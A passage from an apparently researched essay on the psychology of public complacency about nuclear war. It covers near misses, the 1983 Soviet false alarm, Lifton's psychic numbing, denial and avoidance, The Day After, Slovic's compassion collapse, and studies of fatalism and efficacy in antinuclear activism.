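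Even if the risk has been low, deterrence may not be the reason. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, discusses three other explanations: nuclear weapons have rarely been useful in battle, a strong norm called the nuclear taboo forbids their use, and the world has been lucky. He thinks that deterrence and these three each explain part of the record of non-use. Their relative importance matters because a norm might not survive one state breaking it, and past luck does not make the future safer.

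### Learning from rare events

Few people do calculations like these. They are more likely to go by their own experience, which is a poor guide to rare disasters.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options for small amounts of money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others could press a button for each option as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons.

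One reason is that the students took too few samples, typically about 15 per problem, or roughly seven per option. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing it happen. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, while only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent results also influenced choices more than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

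An American born in 1980 has lived for about 46 years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of that would have been 63%, so she would probably have had the same experience as in a much safer world. Unlike the students, she can't collect a larger sample before making up her mind.

Hertwig and colleagues inferred how much weight people gave to rare events from their choices, not from stated probabilities. Someone might therefore sincerely tell a pollster that the chance of nuclear war is one in three but act as if it were far lower. The comparison with nuclear war is loose, however, because the students were playing for cents and people also learn about nuclear war from films, books and the news. Students in the experiment who read descriptions chose as if they gave rare events too much weight.

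People may not take even a narrow escape as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped prevent a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. The risk felt lower to those who knew, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability. Similarly, people in surveys about nuclear war give high estimates of its probability but report little worry.

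Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. In a later study of floods and hurricanes, both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. But a near miss can alarm people if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. An article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, calls such near misses "vulnerable" and those that make the system look robust "resilient". If a few trees happen to stop a mudslide just above a house, the owner may decide that the house is safe or that he should build a wall.

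### The false alarm of 1983

A Soviet false alarm in 1983 has also reassured some people and frightened others. On the night of 26 September, a computer reported with "high reliability" that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported several more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, came to doubt the warning. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not a handful, and radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov, later known as "the man who saved the world", told his commanders that it was a false alarm, though he was not certain.

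Podvig thinks this title exaggerates what happened. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he explains that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles only after nuclear explosions on its own territory. The computer automatically sent the alarm to higher levels of command, at least three of which would have assessed it, and Podvig is certain that somebody would have recognised it as false. At worst, he thinks, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to retaliate but launched nothing. Chatham House also says a preliminary command was possible, but stresses that it would have prepared the chain of command for a launch order.

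Podvig makes a good case that Petrov did not prevent a war single-handedly. But his explanation is less reassuring about false alarms in general, because it depends on a Soviet policy of waiting for explosions before launching, and he says the American system allows a launch on warning. If American officials had detected a preliminary Soviet command in a year as tense as 1983, it might also have alarmed them.

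Petrov worked at a top-secret command centre, so the public could hardly have learned anything from the false alarm at the time. Misreading near misses may therefore explain officials' complacency better than the public's calm, which probably comes more from decades in which people saw nothing happen.

### Luck or safeguards?

In *Too Close for Comfort*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that the world has been lucky. He writes that people, especially in nuclear-armed countries, see the decades since 1945 as proof that deterrence works, although declassified documents and interviews reveal a series of close calls. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, his later research project examined incidents in which technical failures or breaches of procedure helped to avert a catastrophe. Such cases are especially worrying because the rules can't be credited with preventing a disaster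 that was averted only because someone disobeyed them. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas adds that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, and he questions the assumption that the weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution.

Luck and skill can both contribute to the same outcome. Rendall compares deterrence to air travel, where passengers rightly credit the pilot and engineers for a safe landing, even though planes sometimes crash. But air travel is much easier to evaluate than deterrence, because engineers can study millions of flights and learn from every crash.

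Defenders of the safeguards reply that many of these near misses were not very close. *On the brink* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of the weapons had nearly always been careful. Accidents involving warheads also give the defenders some support. In September 1980, a workman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that punctured a fuel tank. The resulting explosion threw the 740-ton silo cover 200 feet into the air, but the nine-megaton warhead landed near the entry gate without detonating. Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes that none of the many other serious accidents with nuclear weapons caused a nuclear explosion either, and questions whether luck could explain that record.

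The more often something goes wrong without causing a disaster, the harder it is to attribute the result to luck alone. If each of the 49 episodes that Tertrais examined had carried a 5% chance of nuclear use, there would have been only an 8% chance of getting through them all. The average risk was therefore probably lower. But even if it was 1%, the world still ran a 39% risk of at least one nuclear attack, so safeguards that work 99 times out of 100 may not be good enough.

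Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. This doesn't mean most near misses lead to disasters, since organisations sometimes fix the problem. A near miss gives more reason for confidence if someone fixed the fault afterwards, but citizens usually can't check this when the fault is in a secret warning system.

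### Does trust in deterrence reduce worry or action?

No study seems to have tested directly whether people who trust deterrence worry less about nuclear war or do less to prevent it. The Chicago Council suggests that trust in deterrence may be why only 28% of its respondents thought Russia was likely to use a nuclear weapon against the United States over its support for Ukraine. But it doesn't report a comparison between respondents who trusted deterrence and those who didn't. Some respondents may have felt safe because of missile defence instead, since 46% were at least somewhat confident that it would protect them and their families in a nuclear war.

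Differences between Republicans and Democrats fit the idea that trust in deterrence makes people calmer. In YouGov's poll, 54% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats said that American nuclear weapons made them feel safer, while 58% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war. But Republicans also had far more confidence in the president who controlled the weapons, which could explain both differences. *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe, 1990) similarly found that, among 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden, women were more concerned about nuclear war than men and less supportive of nuclear weapons. This doesn't show that supporting the weapons made the men calmer.

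Europeans whose country has nuclear weapons are not always less worried about nuclear escalation than those whose country has none. *Fears of nuclear escalation*, from the German political foundation FES, reports that 73% of respondents in nuclear-armed France were worried about nuclear escalation in the Ukraine war, compared with 55% in Germany, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. Respondents in France may not have trusted their country's deterrent, or may have trusted it and worried anyway.

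An experiment could settle more than these comparisons by changing people's trust in deterrence and measuring what else changes. Vranka, Rosendorf and Smetana (2024), in *Causal beliefs about nuclear deterrence drive nuclear attitudes but not policy preferences*, did part of this with 814 American adults. One group read arguments against deterrence, including the fact that India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999 despite both having nuclear weapons. The other group read about international trade. The arguments weakened people's belief in deterrence and made them view nuclear weapons less favourably, but did not significantly change which policies they supported. The researchers did not report any effect on worry or action.

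If losing some faith in deterrence doesn't change which policies people favour, it probably won't make many of them march or write to Congress, which takes more effort. But living through a crisis in which deterrence visibly starts to fail could have a larger effect than the few arguments people read in the experiment.

The Chicago Council also asked people who didn't want to get more involved in nuclear policy why they didn't. Their reasons included a lack of influence, knowledge or time. None of the reported reasons was that nuclear weapons already kept the country safe, although the survey may not have offered that answer.

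## Do people avoid the thought because it is unbearable?

The evidence suggests that most people can bear to think about nuclear war when something reminds them, and that their attention then drifts elsewhere, though some people do push the subject away. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) found it peculiar that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged a constant threat to their existence but did nothing about it. Many psychiatrists and peace activists of the time thought people were defending themselves against fear, because nuclear war was too terrible to think about.

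### Numbness in Hiroshima

The idea comes mainly from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who died in 2025. In April 1962, while in Japan to study young people, he went to Hiroshima and met the psychologist Kubo Yoshitoshi. The historian Zwigenberg writes in *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* (2023) that Lifton was amazed that nobody had attempted a comprehensive study of the bomb's psychological effects in the 17 years since the bombing.

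Others had studied the survivors for different purposes. American teams interviewed them soon after the bombing, mainly to learn how to wage psychological warfare and protect Americans from a nuclear attack. Kubo hoped that survivors' opinions would promote peace. The psychiatrist Konuma Masaho looked for brain injuries and radiation damage, because Japanese psychiatrists at the time preferred physical explanations.

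Lifton spent six months interviewing 75 survivors. He wrote in Partisan Review (1970) that he picked about half of them at random from an official list and the rest because they had been active in dealing with the problems the bomb caused. He came to use the term "psychic numbing" for a diminished capacity or inclination to feel. He told Michigan Public (2023) that people who go through very great trauma "either close down or open out", and numbing was his name for closing down. He thought survivors sometimes needed to be silent for a while, but had to emerge at least partly from the numbness before they could help rebuild their lives and their society.

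Lifton noticed something similar in himself. The first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within a few days the same kinds of stories affected him less. Alexander Leighton, who led the American survey team in Hiroshima in 1945, also described feeling angry at first and then numb. He compared himself to someone in a dream who keeps shutting a nameless thing in boxes while it pushes against the last lid.

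Numbness is now a familiar reaction to trauma. Lifton advised the committee that drafted the definition of post-traumatic stress disorder, which American psychiatrists adopted in 1980. In *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), he describes patients whose numbness alternates with considerable anxiety. Lifton chose half of his Hiroshima sample for their activism, so it can't show how common numbing was there, but there is little reason to doubt that it occurred.

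### From survivors to people under threat

Lifton later applied the idea to people who had faced only the threat of nuclear weapons. His 1982 article, *Beyond psychic numbing*, moves from the lesson of Hiroshima to the illusions that he thought were encouraging preparations for nuclear war. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) lists several of these illusions, including the beliefs that a nuclear war could stay limited, that shelters would save lives and that somebody would rebuild the cities afterwards.

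In an interview for Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, Lifton said that people's response to the danger could no longer be "pure denial", because everyone recognises the possibility of nuclear war in some corner of the mind. In a 2022 conversation with Carroll, he said the mind instinctively shies away from destruction on this scale, and that authorities who don't want people to be too aware of it can encourage the numbness.

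*Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) argued that people who did nothing about nuclear war were "actively working at not caring", rather than indifferent or terrified, and that this effort left them without the energy to act.

The idea is hard to extend to the wider public because a survivor of Hiroshima had felt something overwhelming before the feeling faded, while someone in Ohio in 1983 may never have had a strong feeling about nuclear war. Her low worry could mean that she was suppressing her fear or that she was thinking about her job. Lifton told Carroll that complacency is never as great as it appears, because people have only suppressed the image of a nuclear holocaust. But if calm is taken as suppressed fear and alarm as fear breaking through, no public reaction could count against the theory.

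In *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age* (1986), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz noted that adolescents seemed more worried about nuclear war than adults, which is some evidence that adults had once felt this fear. He thought it unlikely that people learned something reassuring about the world as they grew up, so some active process must be reducing their worry. His best candidate was denial, since young people can hardly choose a career or have children while expecting inevitable doom.

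This conclusion is too strong. Worry can fade without any effort when work, rent and small children take up a person's attention, and Breznitz himself remarked that people have interest rates and diets on their minds. Some of the evidence comes from comparing students with their parents rather than following the same people as they aged, so the students' generation may simply have been more worried.

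### Denial, avoidance and numbing

Writers on nuclear war often use "denial", "avoidance" and "numbing" interchangeably, but the ideas are easier to test if each term has its own meaning. A person in denial doesn't believe some part of the danger is real. A person who avoids the subject accepts that the danger is real but keeps away from reminders of it. A numb person can discuss the danger but feels little. All three differ from ordinary inattention, in which a person seldom thinks about the danger because they seldom have a reason to, rather than to protect themselves from the thought.

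| Explanation | What the person believes | What happens when the subject comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Nuclear war is impossible, far off or survivable | She disputes the evidence |
| Avoidance | It could well happen and would be terrible | She changes the subject, and is distressed if she can't |
| Numbing | It could well happen and would be terrible | She listens and talks, but feels little |
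| Ordinary inattention | It could well happen and would be terrible | She feels worried, then forgets about it |

Most people tell pollsters that nuclear war is a real possibility, so simple denial doesn't describe them. In the 1980s, most Americans also reported fear and sadness, which they wouldn't have felt if they were completely numb.

Breznitz used "denial" more broadly. He thought people retreat through a series of positions as the evidence defeats each one:

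- Relevance: the danger exists but doesn't concern me.
- Urgency: it concerns me, but there is plenty of time.
- Vulnerability: it may come soon, but I will be able to deal with it.
- Responsibility: I couldn't deal with it, but nothing I do would change anything.
- Information: I don't want to hear about it.

Breznitz thought most of the world's "enlightened citizens" were denying responsibility by believing they could do nothing about the threat. On this view, more facts about the horrors of nuclear war would not help, because they would only push people into refusing to listen. But if people really can do nothing, their belief isn't denial, and it is a rival explanation for their inaction.

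Some people certainly avoid the thought. The law professor Kennedy (2022), in *The Conscience of an Anti-War Activist*, wrote that before the invasion of Ukraine he had pushed his fear of nuclear annihilation "to the very edges of my consciousness". It is harder to tell how many people do the same, because someone who successfully avoids a subject looks just like someone who isn't interested in it.

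### Is the calm a defence?

In 1988, a group of psychologists reported three studies that they thought supported denial and numbing as the main reactions to the nuclear threat, because their subjects felt overwhelming fear and sadness. This is odd evidence for numbing, since numb people shouldn't feel overwhelmed. It fits avoidance better, because people have a motive to avoid a thought that upsets them so much. But it doesn't show that they do avoid it. A person can feel grief at the thought of her mother's death without spending her days suppressing that thought.

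Questionnaires have not separated these possibilities well either. One scale that Kause and colleagues describe measured denial by asking whether people held overly optimistic views of humanity's ability to deal with nuclear weapons, so a sincere optimist would count as a denier. Another study measured numbing by asking whether people considered nuclear war a critical issue, tried to learn about it, discussed it or blocked their feelings about it. Only the question about blocking feelings concerns a defence, because a person who finds the subject dull could give a "numb" answer to the others.

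In most findings, people who worry about nuclear war have worse mental health than people who don't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if numbing were an unhealthy defence. In the 1980s, the psychologist Michael Newcomb found that people with more nuclear anxiety had lower self-esteem, used more drugs and felt less supported by others. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* describes a survey of almost 600 university students in Czechia, published in 2023, in which general anxiety and depression were strongly correlated with nuclear anxiety. This may be because anxious people worry about more things. Teenagers who worried about nuclear war also tended to worry about the environment and cancer.

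These correlations are evidence against the view of some psychiatrists that the calm public was ill, but they don't rule out a psychological defence against nuclear fear. Denial can be good for people. In a Boston study cited by Breznitz, heart attack patients who denied what was happening to them were more likely to leave hospital alive. Denying the nuclear threat might help people in the same way. But if this defence leaves no symptoms, psychologists need some other sign to tell it from a lack of interest.

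Therapists took the dread that their long interviews uncovered as a sign that people avoid the thought because it is unbearable. But Fiske pointed out that some of their patients had sought out a therapist known for peace activism, so their dread is weak evidence about people who hadn't. Most people also ignore farm subsidies, which aren't unbearable to think about, so ignoring nuclear policy doesn't by itself need a special explanation.

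The theory also predicts that frightening messages will make people who are already numb more so. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, toured the United States describing what a nuclear warhead would do to each town she spoke in. Activists called these speeches "bombing runs". *Scared stiff* argued that they had this numbing effect, although they also revived committed activists and roused indifferent people. At one speech, a listener interrupted to say that the audience knew all that and wanted to know what it could do.

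Research on fear gives this prediction little support. In an influential 1953 experiment, a mild talk was more effective than a frightening one at persuading ninth graders to brush their teeth. But two later reviews concluded that more frightening messages generally persuade more people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article acknowledged this but argued that the experiments dealt with subjects such as smoking and seat belts, which people start out fearing little. Hardly anyone had studied audiences who were already terrified or numb, partly because frightening them further would be unethical. The article called its own view a "wager".

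It is also hard to frighten people with a message. One of the reviews found a correlation of only 0.36 between how frightening a message was and how frightened its audience became, which means the message accounted for about 13% of the differences in fear. The heckler who wanted to know what to do doesn't sound numb either, because he had taken in the danger.

### What *The Day After* changed

The television film *The Day After* was a natural test of what happens when an abstract danger becomes vivid. Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of its effects.

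After the film, people spent more time thinking about nuclear war and were far less likely to say they put the threat out of their minds. They became more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care, social order, their own survival and the chances of rebuilding the country. Some viewers said the film had frightened or depressed them, and some became more worried, especially those with less education. The emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks, and the extra attention faded after several weeks.

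The film had no measurable effect on policy preferences in national, local or classroom samples, which researchers studied from minutes to months after the broadcast. Views on arms control and defence spending stayed the same, as did people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, their trust in leaders and their belief in their own political influence. The White House, Congress, the networks and the newspapers did not receive large numbers of letters or calls. Some viewers rang an antinuclear phone line or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' campaign group, mostly for information.

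An earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had a similar effect. Researchers who studied it in 1970 found that it made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but didn't change which policies they favoured.

These results fit ordinary inattention better than numbing. Viewers could feel something about nuclear war, and some looked for more information, whereas people avoid a thought they find unbearable. Then their attention moved to other things. Supporters of the numbing explanation could answer that interest faded because the numbness returned, and some viewers did describe the film itself as numbing. But attention to most news stories fades after a few weeks, including stories that nobody finds frightening.

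The test had flaws. People chose whether to watch, and those who found the subject unbearable may have stayed away. An experiment suggested that viewers who expected to be disturbed were more disturbed, so the publicity may also have made the film more upsetting, although the *Bulletin* article says it turned out less frightening than people had expected. People who hadn't watched also thought more about nuclear war afterwards, which suggests that newspaper coverage and conversations mattered more than the film. This makes the film's own effect hard to isolate, but it also suggests that the subject could reach people who had avoided the broadcast.

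The lack of political action isn't strong evidence of a psychological defence either. A single film or programme rarely changes people's political opinions, which come more from their social groups and long-held values. Most Americans already favoured a mutual nuclear freeze, so support had limited room to grow. The film also didn't discuss policy or show viewers anything they could do.

No comparable research seems to exist for more recent works, such as *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a feature film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States. Annie Jacobsen's 2024 book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, which describes a 72-minute war, spent 12 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list and appeared in 14 languages, according to *Why we avoid thinking about nuclear war*, an article by the psychologist Connie Peck in Pearls and Irritations. A *Forbes* reviewer came to support nuclear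 disarmament after reading the book.

Peck thinks such vivid images can overcome the public's avoidance. But one converted reviewer shows little about readers in general, and nobody knows whether he acted on his new opinion. The sales are more informative, because many people evidently choose to spend money and several hours reading about the end of the world. Not everyone, then, finds the thought unbearable, though those who do presumably don't buy such books.

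### When more victims don't mean more feeling

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses "psychic numbing" to mean that people's feelings fail to grow in proportion to the number of victims, which can happen without any suppressed fear. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin (2020) explain this by comparing how people should value lives with how they actually do.

If every life has equal value, the value of saving lives should rise in proportion to their number. It might rise even faster when each further death brings a whole people closer to extinction. But people's concern rises steeply for the first life and then flattens, so two lives don't feel twice as valuable as one, and a threat to 88 people feels about the same as a threat to 87. Sometimes people even care less about a large group than a small one, which Slovic and Lin call compassion collapse.

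Suppose distress grows with the square root of the number of deaths. A hundred deaths then feel ten times as bad as one, and the 88th death adds only about a twentieth as much distress as the first. A rise from 15 million deaths to 200 million multiplies the deaths by about 13 but the distress by less than four.

According to the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, whom Slovic and Lin quote, the expected death toll of the American nuclear war plan grew from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961, as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs. Ellsberg found that no one had newly decided that so much more killing was necessary. Numbness might explain why planners didn't reconsider, but so might routine. By his account, they assumed that the air force would put its new bombs into the old plan.

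Slovic and Lin think numbing could also distort a decision to use nuclear weapons. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause civilian deaths "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, but don't specify how many deaths are excessive, so a planner has to weigh one against the other. If two million deaths feel hardly worse than one million, he may approve an attack that kills millions and sincerely believe it is lawful. They recommend slowing down and calculating, because quick feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

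A 1981 proposal shows that people react differently to one death than to millions. Roger Fisher, an expert on negotiation, suggested implanting the nuclear launch code near a volunteer's heart, so the president would have to kill that person before he could kill millions. Some people objected that this would take an innocent life, and others that it would distort the president's judgment.

Slovic and Lin cite a survey about an imaginary war with Iran as evidence that the public is numb too. Almost 60% of Americans gave priority to protecting US troops and achieving American war aims, even if this meant deliberately killing millions of foreign civilians. This result is disturbing, but numbing is not the only possible explanation. Respondents may have cared more about American soldiers than about Iranians, or thought that the enemy deserved it. Slovic and Lin themselves describe how hatred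 and dehumanising propaganda make mass killing easier, and note that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945. A better test of numbing would give different groups different death tolls. If support hardly fell when the number of victims rose a hundredfold, that would show the insensitivity Slovic describes.

Slovic's numbing, in which each additional death adds less feeling, doesn't explain much of the public's inaction. It can explain why people react similarly to a war that kills ten million and one that kills a hundred million, but either war should still feel far worse than a single murder. Only compassion collapse, in which feeling declines as deaths increase, would make a war feel less bad than a murder, and even that wouldn't explain why people think about nuclear war so seldom.

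### The silence around the subject

Some sociologists have looked for the cause in what people say to each other. Eviatar Zerubavel described how groups stay silent about things all their members know, because each person's silence makes it harder for the next one to speak. Stanley Cohen distinguished between denying a fact and accepting it while ignoring what it implies. The second seems close to the public's attitude to nuclear war. Carol Cohn spent time among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and found that their technical language made it hard to talk about the victims.

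Peck quotes Schell on how this might affect an ordinary person, who would find it hard not to conclude that everything is all right when nobody else shows any alarm. This explanation assumes only that people take each other's calm as a sign of safety. Unlike numbing, it doesn't require anyone to be hiding a terrible fear.

In research by Hamilton and colleagues that Fiske cites, most families reported that they didn't discuss nuclear issues. College students' attitudes resembled what they believed their parents thought, but not what their parents actually thought. Silence could easily have kept this mistake going. People who talked about the film *The Day After* or read about it in the newspaper spent more time thinking about nuclear war. Discussion may have prompted some of that thinking, but people who were already interested would also have been more likely to talk.

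Governments have tried to influence how the public discusses nuclear war. Lifton's 1987 article describes a panel of American experts, including psychiatrists, that reported in November 1956 on how awareness of possible annihilation affected the public. The panel worried that too much awareness would weaken support for policies that carried a substantial risk of nuclear war. It recommended local discussions across the country, in a spirit of "calm deliberation" and with fewer images of disaster. The plan met with little enthusiasm and the government never carried it out, so it shows what some officials wanted but can't explain why the public was calm. Lifton said in the Columbia interview that people would have tended towards numbness even without such efforts.

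Technical language and secrecy probably matter most for particular decisions and incidents. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 was kept secret, so citizens couldn't discuss it at the time. A debate about "counterforce targeting" may put off people who would join a debate about bombing cities. But almost everybody knows that nuclear weapons exist and roughly what they do. Cohn's observations are about specialists, so they are better evidence of how strategists think than of why a nurse or a shopkeeper never mentions the subject.

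People may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with nuclear war. Breznitz suspected that some teenagers used the threat to justify taking drugs and living for today, and that their parents played down the danger in response. A father might do this to get his son to finish school, but the son could conclude that his father wasn't worried about the bomb.

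## Are people resigned because they think nothing can be done?

People who can bear to think about nuclear war may still see no point in doing so. Fatalists believe that nothing they do can change whether a war happens or whether they survive it, and a citizen who thinks she can't prevent a war by herself is probably right. Antinuclear activists are less fatalistic than other people, at least about prevention, but there is little evidence that giving people more confidence makes them act.

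Fiske found no evidence in the surveys she reviewed that ordinary people expected their own actions to have consequences. In student surveys that Bosch and Adams compiled in 1986, only 29% of 327 students in Finland and 33% of 57 at Wesleyan University in the United States said they personally could do anything about nuclear war. The rest said no or didn't know. In both places, the answers were related to whether students thought war was intrinsic to human nature, a belief that could make prevention seem hopeless. These samples are small, old and limited to students, so they give only a rough idea of how common resignation was.

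### How a threat can fail to produce action

Psychologists who study health campaigns have two theories of why frightening people only sometimes changes their behaviour. The first comes from Ronald Rogers's *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, which proposed that a frightening message leads people to judge how bad the event would be, how likely it is and how well the recommended response would work. According to UNC School of Medicine's *protection motivation theory*, these three judgements are multiplied together to give a person's motivation to protect herself, so she has none if she puts any of them at zero.

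Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a woman rates nuclear war 1 for harm and 0.4 for likelihood, and rates writing to Congress 0.02 for usefulness. Her motivation to write is 1 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008. A terrifying film can't raise her harm rating, which is already at the maximum. Persuading her that war is certain would raise her motivation only to 0.02. But if she instead came to rate writing to Congress 0.2 for usefulness, her motivation would be 0.08, ten times what it was.

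Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested a revised theory on 153 student smokers. The students read invented essays that varied how likely and how serious illness was, how much quitting would help and how well a smoker could control the habit. Students intended more strongly to quit when the essay presented illness as likely and when it presented quitting as effective. The results also supported adding a fourth judgement to the theory, self-efficacy, the belief that one is able to take the action. Psychologists call the belief that the action would work response efficacy.

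The second theory, the extended parallel process model, comes from the communication researcher Kim Witte, who based it on 40 years of research on fear. It has more to say about people who are frightened and see no way out:

1. A person judges how serious the threat is and whether it could affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she pays no more attention.
2. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid, and considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could take it.
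3. If she thinks she can do something useful, she tries to control the danger by taking the action.
4. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated.

*The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) illustrates the third step with COVID-19. People who think the disease is a serious danger to them, and that social distancing is easy and effective, can be expected to keep their distance from others. News about nuclear weapons seldom recommends an action like that. Much of it is closer to what Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) call negative efficacy information, which casts doubt on whether the recommended action works or whether people can take it. A speaker who says that nobody would survive, and that one man in Washington or Moscow will decide, gives the audience two reasons to do nothing.

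Some evidence suggests that people try to control their fear of nuclear war. A Californian dissertation, *The possibility of nuclear war*, found that people who were more distressed by the threat also tried harder to escape or avoid it. They may have avoided the subject because it upset them, as the model predicts, but avoiding it had evidently not calmed them.

The evidence that fear backfires when people feel powerless is weaker. A 1982 review by Stephen Sutton found inconsistent support for the idea that people can accept more fear if they believe in the proposed solution. It found strong evidence that people are more willing to act on solutions they think will work, however frightened they are. Worry can also go along with action. In Lee's analysis of a Canadian national survey on chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, worry helped to predict whether people prepared for an attack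 or looked for information, even after accounting for their beliefs and social circumstances.

Both theories also fit smoking better than nuclear war. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, whether or not anyone else quits. A citizen who joins a campaign may believe that a million people could change nuclear policy but that her own presence makes no difference. For her, "Would it work?" could refer to the campaign or to her own part in it, and the theories don't clearly separate the two.

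### Activists, survivalists and fatalists

In a 1983 study by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, activists believed only in one kind of action and survivalists only in another. There could also be a third type, the fatalist, who believes in neither.

| | Can people prevent a nuclear war? | Can people survive one? | What this gives them a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activist | Yes | No | Write letters, donate, campaign |
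| Survivalist | No | Yes | Build a shelter, store food, plan an evacuation |
| Fatalist | No | No | Neither |

In the early 1980s, the ordinary American expected to die in a nuclear war and didn't expect to influence the government, which is close to fatalism. Someone who expected to survive a nuclear war and to influence the government would have reason to store food and to campaign, but would probably still find it easier to do neither.

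Activists blamed governments for the danger but thought citizens had a moral duty to reduce it. They also felt in control of their lives in general. Survivalists blamed historical forces and did not feel they had much effect on their own lives, which is surprising given that they stock shelters. Feeling powerless, then, doesn't always make people passive, because those who think nobody can change the course of history may respond by storing food.

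Hamilton, Chavez and Keilin's outlooks also show that people can be resigned in different ways. Fiske summarises their preliminary survey results, which don't include an estimate of likelihood for every group.

| Outlook | Main idea | How likely they think nuclear war is | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Human goodness will prevent it | – | Little |
| Hedonist | Enjoy life now, because war may come | Highly likely | Moderate |
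| Altruistic fatalist | Nobody can prevent it, so do good in the meantime | Quite possible | Low |
| Deterrentist | Fear of retaliation prevents it | Moderately likely | Some |
| Disarmist | Countries should give up the weapons | – | The most |

Altruistic fatalists worried little and thought that people should work for the good of humanity while they could, so they don't match the usual picture of a person paralysed by despair. An altruistic fatalist who volunteers at a hospital and never signs a petition may seem apathetic to an antinuclear campaigner, but she has chosen a cause in which she expects to achieve something.

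Worry and hopelessness were also separate in surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Powell's University of Chicago thesis describes how Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman split "nuclear anxiety" into nuclear concern, which means worrying often about nuclear war, and nuclear despair, which means expecting annihilation. The two had different patterns of answers, so a teenager could worry often without having given up, or expect annihilation but seldom worry about it.

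### Does a sense of efficacy predict activism?

Activists seem to have more faith than other people that action can work. *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985) used a questionnaire to compare 34 members of peace groups and other campaigners in Michigan with 59 non-activists. The activists felt more politically effective. They also thought nuclear war more likely and more destructive, had stronger emotions about it and felt more personally responsible. Because the groups differed significantly on every scale, it is hard to single out efficacy as the reason the activists were active. The activists were also nearly nine years older on average, and most of the non-activists were students taking a course on social movements.

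People's general sense of control over their lives poorly predicts whether they will protest. *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism* (Schatz, 1991) cites a review of 30 studies that compared this sense of control with political activity. Nineteen found no relationship, five found the expected one, four found the opposite and two had contradictory results. Political efficacy predicted nuclear activism somewhat better, but the findings still disagreed. One team found a relationship in its pilot study but not in its main study.

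Specific beliefs tend to predict activism better than general ones. Tyler and McGraw found that activism was more closely associated with the belief that people could prevent nuclear war than with a general sense of political efficacy. In a 1990 study by Kanofsky, also cited by Schatz, antinuclear activity had a correlation of 0.31 with people's belief in their own influence and 0.29 with their belief in the influence of citizens working together. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in activity between people.

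Wolf and colleagues, whom Fiske cites, tested the judgements that protection motivation theory describes. People were more inclined to get involved if they thought nuclear war was both very likely and very severe, or if they believed both that political action works and that they were capable of it. However, the study measured intentions, and many people who intend to join a campaign never do.

Schatz tried to separate beliefs about oneself from beliefs about people in general. He asked 390 students at the University of Massachusetts whether they agreed with statements about what "I" could do and about what it was possible to do. The students also reported how often they had taken part in various political activities in the past six months. The belief "I can reduce the threat of nuclear war" was much more closely associated with antinuclear activity than the belief "I can influence the government"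 was. For the impersonal statements, the association with activity did not differ between those about nuclear war and those about government. Students can evidently believe that petitions reduce the threat while thinking that their own signature makes no difference.

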